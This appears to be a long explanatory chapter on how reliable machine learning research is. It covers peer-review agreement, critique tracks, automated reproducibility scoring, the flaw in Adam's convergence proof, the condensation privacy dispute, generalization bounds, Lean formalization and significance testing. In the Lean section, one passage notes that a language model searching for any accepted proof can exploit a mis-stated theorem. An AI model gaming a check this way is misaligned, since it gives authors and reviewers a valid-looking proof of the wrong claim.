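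Agreement among reviewers can rise while selection gets worse. After the first round of reviews, ICLR reviewers discuss a paper and often move their ratings closer together. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated these changes for 2025 without giving the reviewers any new information. Agreement went up, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can also correct a reviewer's misunderstanding. The simulation leaves this out, so it doesn't show that discussion does harm. The model also defines a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' judgments have in common, so a mistake they share would count as part of that quality.

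The decision to accept a paper also depends on more than whether its claims are true. Two committees may agree that a proof is right but disagree about whether anyone needs the theorem. They may also disagree about correctness. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that one committee had sometimes missed an incorrect proof that the other noticed. The disagreement rate includes both kinds of case, so it cannot be used to estimate how many accepted papers contain false results. Agreement also does not show that either committee checked the proofs.

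Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers over the next seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. They use citations to measure influence, and a paper with a serious mistake can also be influential.

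Language models may make reviews more consistent. *APRES* (2026) reports an experiment, based on the two at NeurIPS, in which committees of language models agreed with one another more often than human committees had. As in the example of counting references, consistent verdicts may still be wrong, because a model may repeat its mistakes.

### Correcting a paper after publication

Machine learning conferences have few ways to correct a flawed paper once it has passed review. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, compare conferences with journals, which can publish corrections or force a retraction. The largest conferences have no editorial board that could remove such a paper, and they cannot compel authors to withdraw it. ICLR allows public comments during review, but few people see them and no independent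 expert checks them.

A paper that won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022 claimed that a method of compressing training data also protected privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a simple baseline, and that the proof assumed something stronger than the result it was supposed to establish. Some objections are never published as papers. One researcher found that the inventors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher posted the finding on Twitter but didn't write it up, saying that the field would not value such a publication.

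Schaeffer and colleagues consider it impractical to prevent such cases through better reviewing. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, while finding and demonstrating a deep flaw can take much longer. They acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal. Several of their examples are disputes in which Schaeffer and colleagues took part.

One proposal is for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each to create a track for papers that re-examine earlier ones. Reviewers would require a critique to be rigorous and constructive and to address something central to the original paper, and they would also consider how influential that paper was. The original authors could respond during the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

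The track would cover more than failures to reproduce a result, because a repeatable experiment can still mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues use the example of "model collapse", the prediction that models will rapidly get worse as they train on text and images produced by earlier models. The prediction followed from assuming that each new model trains only on the last one's output. In later studies, models that trained on a mixture of real and generated data got little or no worse.

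One of the three objections the paper considers is that conferences already accept important refutations. For example, NeurIPS accepted a 2021 paper which found that many methods in deep reinforcement learning were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. The paper argues in reply that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of older work, and occasionally have ties to the people who wrote it. It also argues that the 2021 refutation came up to six years after the research it examined, when others had already wasted time on that research.

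Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, which the reviewing criteria and the right of reply are meant to prevent. The last is that a refutation can itself be wrong. In one case, researchers argued that a defence against manipulated inputs did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. The proposed safeguards are strict standards and several rounds of exchange between the two sides. These are only a partial answer, because the critiques would go to the same overloaded reviewers, who would have no extra time to check them even though critics would have more time to prepare them.

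The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began as an exercise on ICLR 2018 papers and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026 (*MLRC 2026*). NeurIPS welcomes successful, partial and failed reproductions. TMLR publishes the papers, and their authors present them at the conference, but they are not part of the NeurIPS proceedings.

The new track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. Papers must focus mainly on reproducibility, although they may also examine whether a claim holds more generally. The track also covers only claims published since 2025, so it would exclude a critique of the 2022 privacy paper.

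### Automatic checks of reproducibility

Repeating a study by hand is slow, so several teams have tried to automate at least part of the assessment. *ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, also called ARA, that uses a language model to assess whether a paper contains enough information for someone else to repeat the study. The system reads the paper's text but runs no code.

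ARA turns the paper into a diagram that links the study's data and assumptions to its methods, experiments and results. It rates each item in the diagram from 1 (missing information) to 4 (enough detail to repeat that part independently) and uses these ratings to calculate a content score between 0 and 1. A second score, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the items connect, for example whether the reader can trace each table back to an experiment.

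The overall score is the square root of the content score multiplied by the connection score. A paper that scores 0.9 for content and 0.1 for connection receives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, whereas a simple average would be 0.5. The formula prevents a detailed description from making up for missing links.

Riehl and colleagues tested ARA on 213 articles from *ReScience C*, a journal that publishes attempts to reproduce earlier computational studies. ARA's accuracy against human assessments was about 61%, but its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was only 12%. The error checker's 83.2% precision and 60% recall would give an F1 score of about 70%, although it had a different task. Accuracy can be much higher than F1 when one rating is very common. If 61 of 100 papers deserved the same rating, a program that gave every paper that rating would be 61% accurate without distinguishing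 between any of them.

ARA's ratings differed from the human ones by about one level on average, and they were usually too high. That is a large error on a four-level scale. If the human ratings were spread evenly, a program that rated everything 2 would have the same average error. ARA was more consistent than accurate. When the researchers repeated the assessment with their preferred model, the overall score typically varied by only about 0.03.

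The system did best on data sources and results, which papers usually describe explicitly, and worst on methods and experiments. Riehl and colleagues point out that the human raters had tried to repeat the studies, so they could run into obstacles that the text didn't reveal. They propose ARA as an aid to reviewers, who could use it to find missing details and ask the authors for them. Someone would still have to run the experiments to check the reported numbers.

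## Theorems about learning algorithms

Some theorems about learning algorithms, like the one in the coding-assistant paper, state that training converges. Others bound a system's error on new data, or how much an outsider can learn about the people whose records were used in training. A correctly proved theorem holds wherever its assumptions do. A reader can still draw a false conclusion about a real system if the proof contains a mistake, if the system violates an assumption, or if the theorem's conclusion is too weak to matter. All three have happened with prominent results.

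### The mistake in Adam's convergence proof

Networks learn through many small changes to their weights. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. It then computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Plain gradient descent moves each weight downhill by a distance proportional to its slope.

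Adam, a method that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, adjusts this distance separately for each weight. It keeps a running average m of the weight's recent slopes and a running average v of their squares. If g is the latest slope, Adam makes three calculations:

- new m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g
- new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²
- new weight = old weight − α × m / √v

The step size α controls how far the weights move. The settings β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1, and higher values make the averages depend more on older slopes. Because Adam divides by √v, a weight whose slopes are usually tiny still moves at a useful speed. Adam became the standard method for training neural networks, including large language models. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) puts the original paper's citation count at nearly 250,000.

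That paper included a theorem about Adam's regret. In each round, Adam sets the weights before receiving the loss for that round. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight. Kingma and Ba claimed that the average regret per round shrinks to zero, so that in the long run Adam does as well as the best fixed weights.

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, disproved the claim with a counterexample that has a single weight x, restricted to values between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, where C is greater than 2, and −x in all other rounds. Three consecutive losses add up to (C − 2)x, which is lowest at x = −1. Adam nevertheless ends up at x = +1, the worst allowed value, when β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²).

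The table shows one cycle of three rounds for C = 3, where β₂ is 0.1, after v has settled into a repeating pattern. A minus sign means a move toward the correct answer, −1.

| Round in the cycle | Slope g | √v | Adam's move | Plain gradient descent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05α | −3α |
| 2 | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76α | +1α |
| 3 | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97α | +1α |
| Whole cycle | | | +0.68α | −1α |

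The steep slope in round 1 raises v at once, so Adam cuts its one good move to about a third of the size. v falls again by rounds 2 and 3, and Adam makes the bad moves at almost full size. Once Adam reaches x = +1, its losses add up to 1 in every cycle, compared with −1 for the best fixed value. Its regret therefore grows by 2 every three rounds, so in the long run its average regret never falls below about 0.67 per round.

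The original proof wrongly assumed that the effective step size, α/√v, never increases from one round to the next. In this example it more than doubles between rounds 1 and 2, because √v drops from 2.86 to 1.31.

Nobody trains networks with the example's β₂ of 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ below √β₂, Adam fails on some sequence of losses. This covers the usual recommendation of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, as well as the 0.9 and 0.95 that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. The losses have to become more extreme as β₂ approaches 1. Heilman and Mohanty estimate that a β₂ of 0.999 requires a slope of about 1,000 in the rare steep round, against −1 in the others.

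Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant called AMSGrad, which prevents such increases in the effective step size by dividing by the square root of the largest v so far. Its convergence proof was also faulty. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) showed that the proof treated certain settings as equal when they were not, a problem that Adam's proof shared, and gave a new proof for AMSGrad.

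A mistaken derivation can also affect later experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a formula from a 2020 OpenAI paper for how much a language model's output changes when it writes several answers and keeps the best. The formula was supposed to be exact but gives only a loose upper bound. Other researchers used it to study what happens when a model is optimized too strongly for an imperfect measure of quality, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no one who had checked whether correcting the formula would change the earlier results.

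### Why Adam works in practice

Adam trained networks successfully both before and after researchers noticed the mistake in its convergence proof, and most later users did not adopt AMSGrad's modification. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, attribute this success to the order in which the problem and Adam's settings are chosen. The counterexamples fix the settings first and then use losses constructed to make Adam fail with those settings, whereas researchers training a network start with the problem and adjust the settings until training goes well.

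In the three-round example with C = 3, raising β₂ from 0.1 to 0.999 makes v average over so many rounds that √v stays close to 1.91 throughout the cycle. Adam then moves by about −0.52α per cycle, toward the correct answer. Making Adam fail at this setting would require different losses.

Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges when β₁ is below √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem and rises with the number of batches in the dataset. They assume that gradients change smoothly as the weights change, and that the gradients on individual batches don't differ too much from the gradient on the whole dataset. They also prove that when β₂ is too small, the weights grow without bound on some problems that satisfy the same assumptions. They tested 2,500 combinations of settings on two standard sets of small images. Training went well for nearly every β₁ when β₂ was large,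 and the error was 1.4 times higher in a region where both were small.

Their conclusion is weaker than the one Kingma and Ba claimed. Adam approaches a critical point, where the slope is zero in every direction, but in general it reaches only the neighbourhood of one. A critical point may be a good solution or a mediocre one that no small change improves. The theorem therefore supports using Adam, and raising β₂ if training goes badly, especially with small batches, but it doesn't guarantee a good network.

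Heilman and Mohanty strengthened the negative result in July 2026. They proved that Adam can fail for every fixed β₁ and β₂, including the pairs that Reddi and colleagues had left open, with slopes no steeper than 3. The steep slope is 2 + δ, where δ is a small positive number, and the other two are still −1. The result also holds for several relatives of Adam, and for Adam itself if the losses arrive in random order. It is compatible with the positive theorem because δ depends on β₁ and β₂. For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam converges to the wrong end of the interval, but its average regret is below 0.00004 because the formulas in their proof require δ to be below about 0.00005.

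Heilman and Mohanty also found gaps in Zhang and colleagues' proof of divergence. For example, some of its functions are discontinuous, and one condition seems to exclude settings that the theorem is supposed to cover. They think the discontinuity can be fixed and suggest another example that should restore the full result. Specialists were still correcting one another's proofs about Adam more than a decade after it appeared, even though its update rule is only three lines long.

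### An assumption that already implied privacy

The dispute over *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022), which won an ICML award, centred on an assumption. The paper studied dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller set of synthetic examples. For example, a shop could condense its photographs of customers and send only the synthetic images to the company that trains its model. Dong and colleagues argued that condensation protects the customers' privacy as well as saving computation.

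A theorem on dataset condensation states that if one customer's photograph is removed from n originals before they are condensed into m synthetic images, the probabilities of the different models that training might produce change by an amount of order m/n. With 50 synthetic images made from 5,000 originals, m/n is 0.01, but the theorem does not specify the constant to multiply this by.

The result resembles differential privacy, the field's standard mathematical definition of privacy. A procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the outcome about whether that person's record was included.

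The proof needs a description of how training turns data into a model. Dong and colleagues assumed that training produces each possible set of weights with a probability proportional to e^(−L), where L is the total loss of those weights on the training data. They justified this by pointing out that training is random, so repeated runs on the same data give different weights.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, replied that this formula is the exponential mechanism, a well-known recipe for differential privacy. It guarantees an ε of twice the range of the loss on one example. If that loss runs from 0 to 1, ε is 2, and one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², about 7.4. A model trained this way would be private even without condensation. The randomness of ordinary training doesn't imply that it follows this formula.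 If it did, outsiders would struggle to tell whose records were used to train an ordinary model. They can often tell, which is the problem that Dong and colleagues set out to solve.

The assumption came from earlier research on attacks, where it was harmless because nobody used it to derive a privacy guarantee. The critics also objected that the theorem covers a version of condensation too simple to be useful. If the synthetic images start as random noise, this version only shifts them so that their average matches that of the originals. Because the method uses only the average, the resulting images reveal little about any one photograph, but they are also poor training data for a network.

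Dong and colleagues also ran experiments in which an attacker tried to guess which images belonged to the original training set. They measured the attacker's "advantage", which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for perfect guessing. The advantage was 1.06%, plus or minus 1.20, for one method of condensation, and 92.8% for a baseline trained on a random 1% of the original images. Carlini and colleagues found that the two figures came from different tests. In the baseline's test, half of the images came from the model's own training set, which made guessing much easier. Under the same test as the condensation method, the baseline's figure was 1.6%, so the experiment gave no significant evidence that condensation reduced the attacker's advantage.

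In another test, Carlini and colleagues condensed two datasets that differed by a single image, in a category with only one or two images. An attacker could always tell which dataset a model came from. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires far more original images than synthetic ones, but differential privacy has to hold for every dataset. They also trained the same type of network with an established differentially private method, which gave a provable ε of 8 and an accuracy of 61%, compared with 59% for condensation.

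Later papers on condensation are more careful. *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025) warns against confusing resistance to attacks in experiments with a formal guarantee. *SoK* (2025), a survey of ways to reduce the data that machine learning needs, finds no formal privacy guarantee for condensed data unless the method includes explicit privacy constraints. A reviewer could have checked every line of the original derivation and still missed the problem, because it concerns whether the formula describes real training.

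### How a correct bound can be useless

Many theorems in learning theory concern the gap between a model's error on its training data and its true error, which is its error rate on all the cases it could be given. A generalization bound is an upper limit on this gap. The simplest takes only a few steps to derive.

The starting point is a single model, fixed before anyone collects the data. If the n test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as later cases, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

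Training chooses a model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for whichever model it picks. Let |H| be the number of models that training could possibly produce. The probability that at least one of them has a gap larger than t is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, or |H| × 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ, such as 0.05, and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

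gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

A network with a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples, dividing ln|H| by twice that number and taking the square root gives a bound of about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but uninformative, and researchers call it vacuous. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take more than a billion examples, although networks of this size often do well with far fewer.

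The same formula applies to a held-out test set. The model is fixed before testing, so |H| is 1 and ln|H| is 0. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.014. The measured error therefore has at least a 95% chance of being within 1.4 percentage points of the true error. If a team tests 100 models on the same cases and picks the best, |H| is 100 and the bound rises to about 0.020. These figures hold only if later cases come from the same source as the test cases, so they no longer apply after a distribution shift, in which the inputs change.

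### Finding bounds that say something about deep networks

A bound that counts every possible network is looser than necessary, since training would never produce most of them. For decades theorists have used subtler measures of how flexible a set of models is. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts a 2017 experiment that exposed a problem with this approach. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that the deep networks people use in practice can easily fit random data. A network can, for instance, memorize images with randomly assigned labels, reaching zero training error while doing no better than chance on new images. Any bound that covers all networks of that size has to cover this one, so it must allow for a large gap between training error and error on new images, even for a network that has learned something real.

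Uniform convergence bounds the gap between training error and true error for all models in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this approach can fail even when the set contains only the networks that the training method finds on the actual data. They constructed problems on which gradient descent finds classifiers with very low true error, then applied uniform convergence to those classifiers alone. If the classifiers are wrong on at most 1% of new cases, the best error bound that the usual two-sided form of uniform convergence can give is still above 99%.

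The result covers particular constructed problems, so the "may" in the title is deliberate. Nagarajan's later *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence might still explain generalization if training includes an explicit penalty, such as one on large weights.

Several teams have since obtained non-vacuous bounds by using compression. Before seeing the data, they assign higher probability to models with shorter descriptions. A penalty that depends on the chosen model then replaces the term ln|H| in the formula. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the penalty for a model that compresses to C bits is at most C × ln 2 + 2 × ln C. This does not improve the bound for a network that needs 32 million bits, but for one that needs only 80 bits, the penalty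 is about 64. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the smaller network's gap is at most about 0.06.

A small change to an existing language model can fit into 80 bits. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, started from language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They adapted these judges to new safety rules by training very few numbers. In their most compact example, a model with 32 layers gets one two-bit number per layer and a 16-bit scale that all the layers share, for a total of 80 bits. Separate scales for the layers would bring the total to 576 bits, which would raise the limit in the calculation above from 0.06 to about 0.14. The billions of weights in the original model do not count toward the total, because they were fixed before anyone drew the new data.

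Lamb and colleagues tested five judges on four benchmarks and obtained non-vacuous and often tight bounds. They present this as a way to train on all the scarce labelled examples instead of holding some back for a test. The guarantee holds only if the original judge was chosen without using the new examples, and if the model under supervision, its instructions, its method of choosing words and the mix of user requests all stay the same. If a change in any of these alters the distribution of cases, the bound has to be recomputed on new data. The bound limits only the average error, so a judge could satisfy it and still be wrong about nearly every case of some rare but dangerous kind.

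In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained similar guarantees for models that learn mathematics, programming and other tasks by trial and error, with a program grading their answers. The theorem depends only on the final model, so they could first train a large set of weights freely and then train a very compact set to reproduce what the large one had learned. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy, and 9–51% above that of the model before this training. However, the compact versions kept only 84–97% of the accuracy of the models they were trained to reproduce.

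Bounds for the main training of a language model are harder to get, because they have to account for all the weights. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found the first such bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, for models with up to nearly a billion weights. They had to compress these models so heavily that the text came out ungrammatical. The 2024 bound treats single tokens (words or pieces of words) as the data rather than whole documents, which makes n far larger. It is non-vacuous for LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights that writes good text.

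For such models, though, "non-vacuous" only means better than guessing the next token at random. The 2024 bound also concerns an unusual quantity, which is how well the model would predict a token in its training texts if that token were drawn again and the text before it stayed the same. Lotfi and colleagues state that the bound gives no guarantee for contexts the model hasn't seen, although an estimate of this quantity closely tracked several models' performance on other tasks.

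More recent work uses bounds to explain why larger models do better. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) attributes the improvement partly to the loss varying less from token to token and to larger models losing less performance when their weights are rounded. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a more efficient compression method that gives tighter bounds for larger models, even if the amount of data stays the same.

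*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) describes the best current bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than ordinary held-out tests for estimating a particular model's error. A team that wants to know how often its coding assistant fails should therefore set aside 10,000 tasks for testing if it can. A bound based on compression is more useful when labelled data are scarce, or when the team wants to know why the assistant generalizes at all.

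### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing both mathematics and programs. An author writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and a proof, and Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Mathlib, a large shared library, supplies standard results that have passed the same check. If an author leaves a gap, the code has to contain the placeholder "sorry" or an additional axiom, and anyone can search for these. Readers therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a person or a language model.

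Lean would have rejected Adam's original proof at the claim that the effective step size never increases, because that claim can't be validly derived. It would have accepted a proof of privacy that started from the exponential formula, since the conclusion follows from the formula. It would also accept the bound of 15. Machine checking protects against mistakes in the derivation, but people still have to judge the assumptions and the importance of the result.

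People also have to check that the formal statement means what the author intended. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another rounds down, so 335/500 is 0. If someone defined the coding assistant's failure rate as failed tasks divided by total tasks but forgot to convert both counts to real numbers first, Lean would accept a proof that an assistant with 335 failures in 500 tasks has a failure rate below 1%. Every step would be valid, but the theorem would be about a different quantity from the one in the paper. Someone could also mistakenly include assumptions that contradict one another, from which any conclusion follows.

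### What PaperFormalizer found

Ordinary language often allows several formal readings, and only the author knows which is right. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system from October 2026 in which language models split a paper into its definitions, assumptions and results, and review each for mistakes and ambiguities. The models then write the statements and proofs in Lean. The system stops to ask the author when it cannot determine what a statement means, or when a repair would substantially change a main result.

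Its developers tried it on three of their own papers, whose proofs they had presumably believed. In one paper, five of seven results needed some revision, and in another, 15 of 29 did. These papers are not a random sample, and a single mistake can affect several results. In the paper with seven results, the errors came from one proposition and one lemma.

The proposition gives a formula for calculating the effect of a treatment under extreme conditions from observed data, such as the effect of a flood defence in the worst floods. The paper assumed that people who receive the treatment and people who don't would respond to it alike overall. The proof needed the stronger assumption that they would also respond alike under those extreme conditions.

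The system's reviewer, a language model, constructed a case that separates the two. A coin toss decides who gets the treatment. Conditions have a severity W, which is at least 1 and occasionally very large. Those who receive the treatment gain W, and those who don't would have gained T(W), which has the same distribution as W but is large when W is small and close to 1 when W is large. The treatment's average benefit is therefore the same for both groups, as the printed assumption requires, but its benefit in extreme conditions is quite different.

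To measure the extreme effect, the paper takes only cases in which W exceeds a high threshold t, divides the benefit by t, and lets t grow. In this example, the average of W/t in those cases is 3/2. The formula gives 3/2 because it relies on people who received the treatment, but the true effect is an average over both groups. The treated half contributes half of 3/2, and the untreated half contributes almost nothing because a gain close to 1 is negligible next to a huge t. The true effect is therefore 3/4, and the formula gives twice that.

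The developers kept the formula and added the missing conditions. Other repairs weakened the results. For one lemma, the reviewer found a case in which the estimation error shrinks more slowly than the lemma stated, so the stated bound almost never holds as the amount of data grows. Lean accepted proofs of all seven revised results, with no gaps and no additional axioms. The run also recorded 94 places where the system had made an intended meaning explicit. The author has to read these because a misinterpretation could lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

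### The case for attaching Lean proofs, and the cost

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, argue that proofs in machine learning theory have become too long, and draw on too many branches of mathematics, for human reviewers to check reliably. For example, one part of the proof of the positive theorem about Adam took about 44 pages in the 2022 conference version and about 18 in the later paper. A reviewer with a Lean file could concentrate on the definitions and the statement. Lean proofs are also easier to build on, because the next researcher can import a checked result with its exact assumptions.

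Zhang, Lee and Liu formalized a substantial part of the theory behind generalization bounds in Lean, and had to supply conditions and steps that standard textbooks leave out. The researchers planned the arguments and divided them into pieces, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the proofs. The project still took about 500 hours of supervised work and produced about 30,000 lines of code. Much of the effort went into general tools that Mathlib lacked, so later projects should need less. *PaperFormalizer* gives a similar reason for letting authors share their verified papers. It also reduces the work for a single paper by usually taking cited results as assumptions, but Lean would not detect a mistake in one of those results.

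Some papers already include machine-checked proofs. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, checked their two main theorems in Lean and linked to the code in the margin. They studied tree tensor networks, simplified models that are easier to analyse than ordinary neural networks. One theorem shows that, under certain conditions, any solution that no small change can improve is the best solution, so training cannot get stuck at a worse one. Training may still take impractically long, because the loss can be almost flat around other points where the slope is zero. Lean confirms the theorem, but readers need the rest of the paper to learn that it guarantees little about the speed of training.

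Formal proofs can establish more about a real system when the algorithm has a precisely defined task. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) used language models to write Lean proofs for 89 published algorithms, most of which make language models cheaper to run. Papers rarely state all the assumptions behind such algorithms, and some assumptions appear only in the code. The algorithms included 26 methods of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them together. Such a method is exact if it produces text with the same probabilities as the large model would alone. The project proved this for eight published methods, including five whose papers had claimed it without proof. These theorems hold whatever the large model's weights are, but a team still has to measure how much time each method saves.

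Language models reduce the labour of writing formal proofs and make the choice of statement more important. A model that searches for any proof Lean will accept can exploit a slip such as the rounded failure rate, because the slip makes the theorem easier to prove. To reduce this risk, *PaperFormalizer* has one company's model write most of the Lean code and another company's model help review it. It also links every formal statement to the sentence it represents in the paper, so the author can compare them.

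## Experiments and statistical significance

Theorems rarely show that one training method works better than another in practice, so researchers usually support such claims with experiments. For the coding assistant, the team has to decide whether the rise from 155 solved tasks to 165 came from a better method or from luck. The right test depends on what the team wants to claim.

### Testing the two-point gain

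Suppose first that the team tested each assistant on a separate set of 500 tasks. A success rate p measured on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.07 points for the old assistant and 2.10 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is √(2.07² + 2.10²), or about 2.9 points.

Dividing the two-point gain by its standard error of 2.9 gives a z-score of about 0.7. If the assistants were equally good, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of such experiments, so only a value outside that range is significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 2 ± 1.96 × 2.9, or roughly −4 to 8 points. The new assistant could be much better or somewhat worse, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the two are equal.

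Two scores can have error bars that don't overlap and still not differ significantly. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI companies that draw error bars at all almost always show one standard error. If each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points, these bars stop overlapping at a gap of about 4.2 points, but a significant result needs a gap of 5.8.

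The team can also calculate how many tasks it would have needed. The power of an experiment is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real difference of a certain size. For 80% power, the number of tasks per system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²,

where d is the true difference and 0.84 is the value that a normally distributed z-score stays below 80% of the time. With p₁ = 0.31, p₂ = 0.33 and d = 0.02, n is about 8,500. With 500 tasks per system, the power is only about 10%. A significant result from such a small experiment would also exaggerate the improvement, because the measured gap has to reach 5.8 points to count, nearly three times the true one.

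*evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard test sets in language processing are too small to detect many of the effects that papers report as significant. Results can be inconclusive even on a larger benchmark. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), additional training raised a coding model's score from 439 to 474 of 731 tasks, a gain of 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −0.2 to 9.7, p = 0.059). The evidence for an improvement was stronger when the researchers combined three task sets released after they had collected the training data (p = 0.004).

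### Comparing results task by task

Researchers usually test both systems on the same tasks. They can then compare the results task by task, which removes much of the variation due to some tasks being harder than others. Suppose the two assistants had these results on one shared set of 500 tasks:

| | New assistant succeeds | New assistant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant succeeds | 120 | 35 |
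| Old assistant fails | 45 | 300 |

The totals are still 155 and 165, but the assistants' results differ on only 80 tasks, or 16%. The standard error of the difference is now about √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points instead of 2.9. If the results kept differing at the same rate, 80% power would require both assistants to attempt the same 3,100 or so tasks, rather than 8,500 separate tasks each.

McNemar's test uses only the 80 tasks on which the assistants disagreed. If the assistants were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 35 would then occur about 31% of the time, so the gain is still not significant. But if the assistants had disagreed on only ten tasks and the new one had solved all ten, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. The scores would again be 31% and 33%, so readers can't do the test if a paper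 reports only the two percentages.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) uses the same formula to find the smallest gap between two systems that a benchmark can detect. Five disagreements, all in one system's favour, give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six. Six tasks are 1.2 points on a 500-task benchmark but 12.5 points on a 48-task one. In practice each system solves some tasks that the other doesn't, and in simulations of a 48-task set, the true gap had to be 20.7 points for 80% power. On AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks, the six-task minimum is 18.2 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst systems.

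Leaderboards can rank entries whose scores do not differ significantly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied McNemar's test to the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and found no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries. On a larger version of the benchmark, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs differed significantly.

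### Three sources of variation

A score can change because researchers chose different tasks, got different answers from the same model on the same tasks, or retrained the model with another random seed. Which of these sources of variation matters depends on the claim being made.

| What varies | How to measure it | Claim it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of tasks | Spread of results across tasks | This model does better on tasks of this kind, including new ones |
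| The model's answers | Repeated runs of one model on the same tasks | This model would get about the same score again |
| The training seed | Repeated training, then testing of every resulting model | This training method produces better models |

*A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) similarly distinguishes comparing trained models from comparing the methods that produce them. A company choosing between two finished assistants only needs to compare the models. The coding-assistant team needs to compare methods, because it proposes a training method for others to use.

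The standard error of 2.1 points for each assistant accounts for the choice of tasks and, for a single run, the randomness of the answers, but not for the training seed. In the earlier example, five training runs of the new method averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Suppose five runs of the old method score 31%, 29%, 32%, 30% and 33%, which average 31% with the same standard deviation. The difference between the averages is then 1 point, half the original gain, with a standard error of 1 point and a p-value of about 0.35. To detect a true two-point gain with 80% power, the team would have to train each method about ten times, and the conclusion would hold only for these 500 tasks.

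The random seed can affect results more than the changes researchers want to study. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model with 35 billion weights scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 after the same additional training with three different seeds. The standard deviation of 4.4 points exceeded the effect of every change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tried. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights. Substantial differences remained when the order of the training data was fixed and only the starting weights varied.

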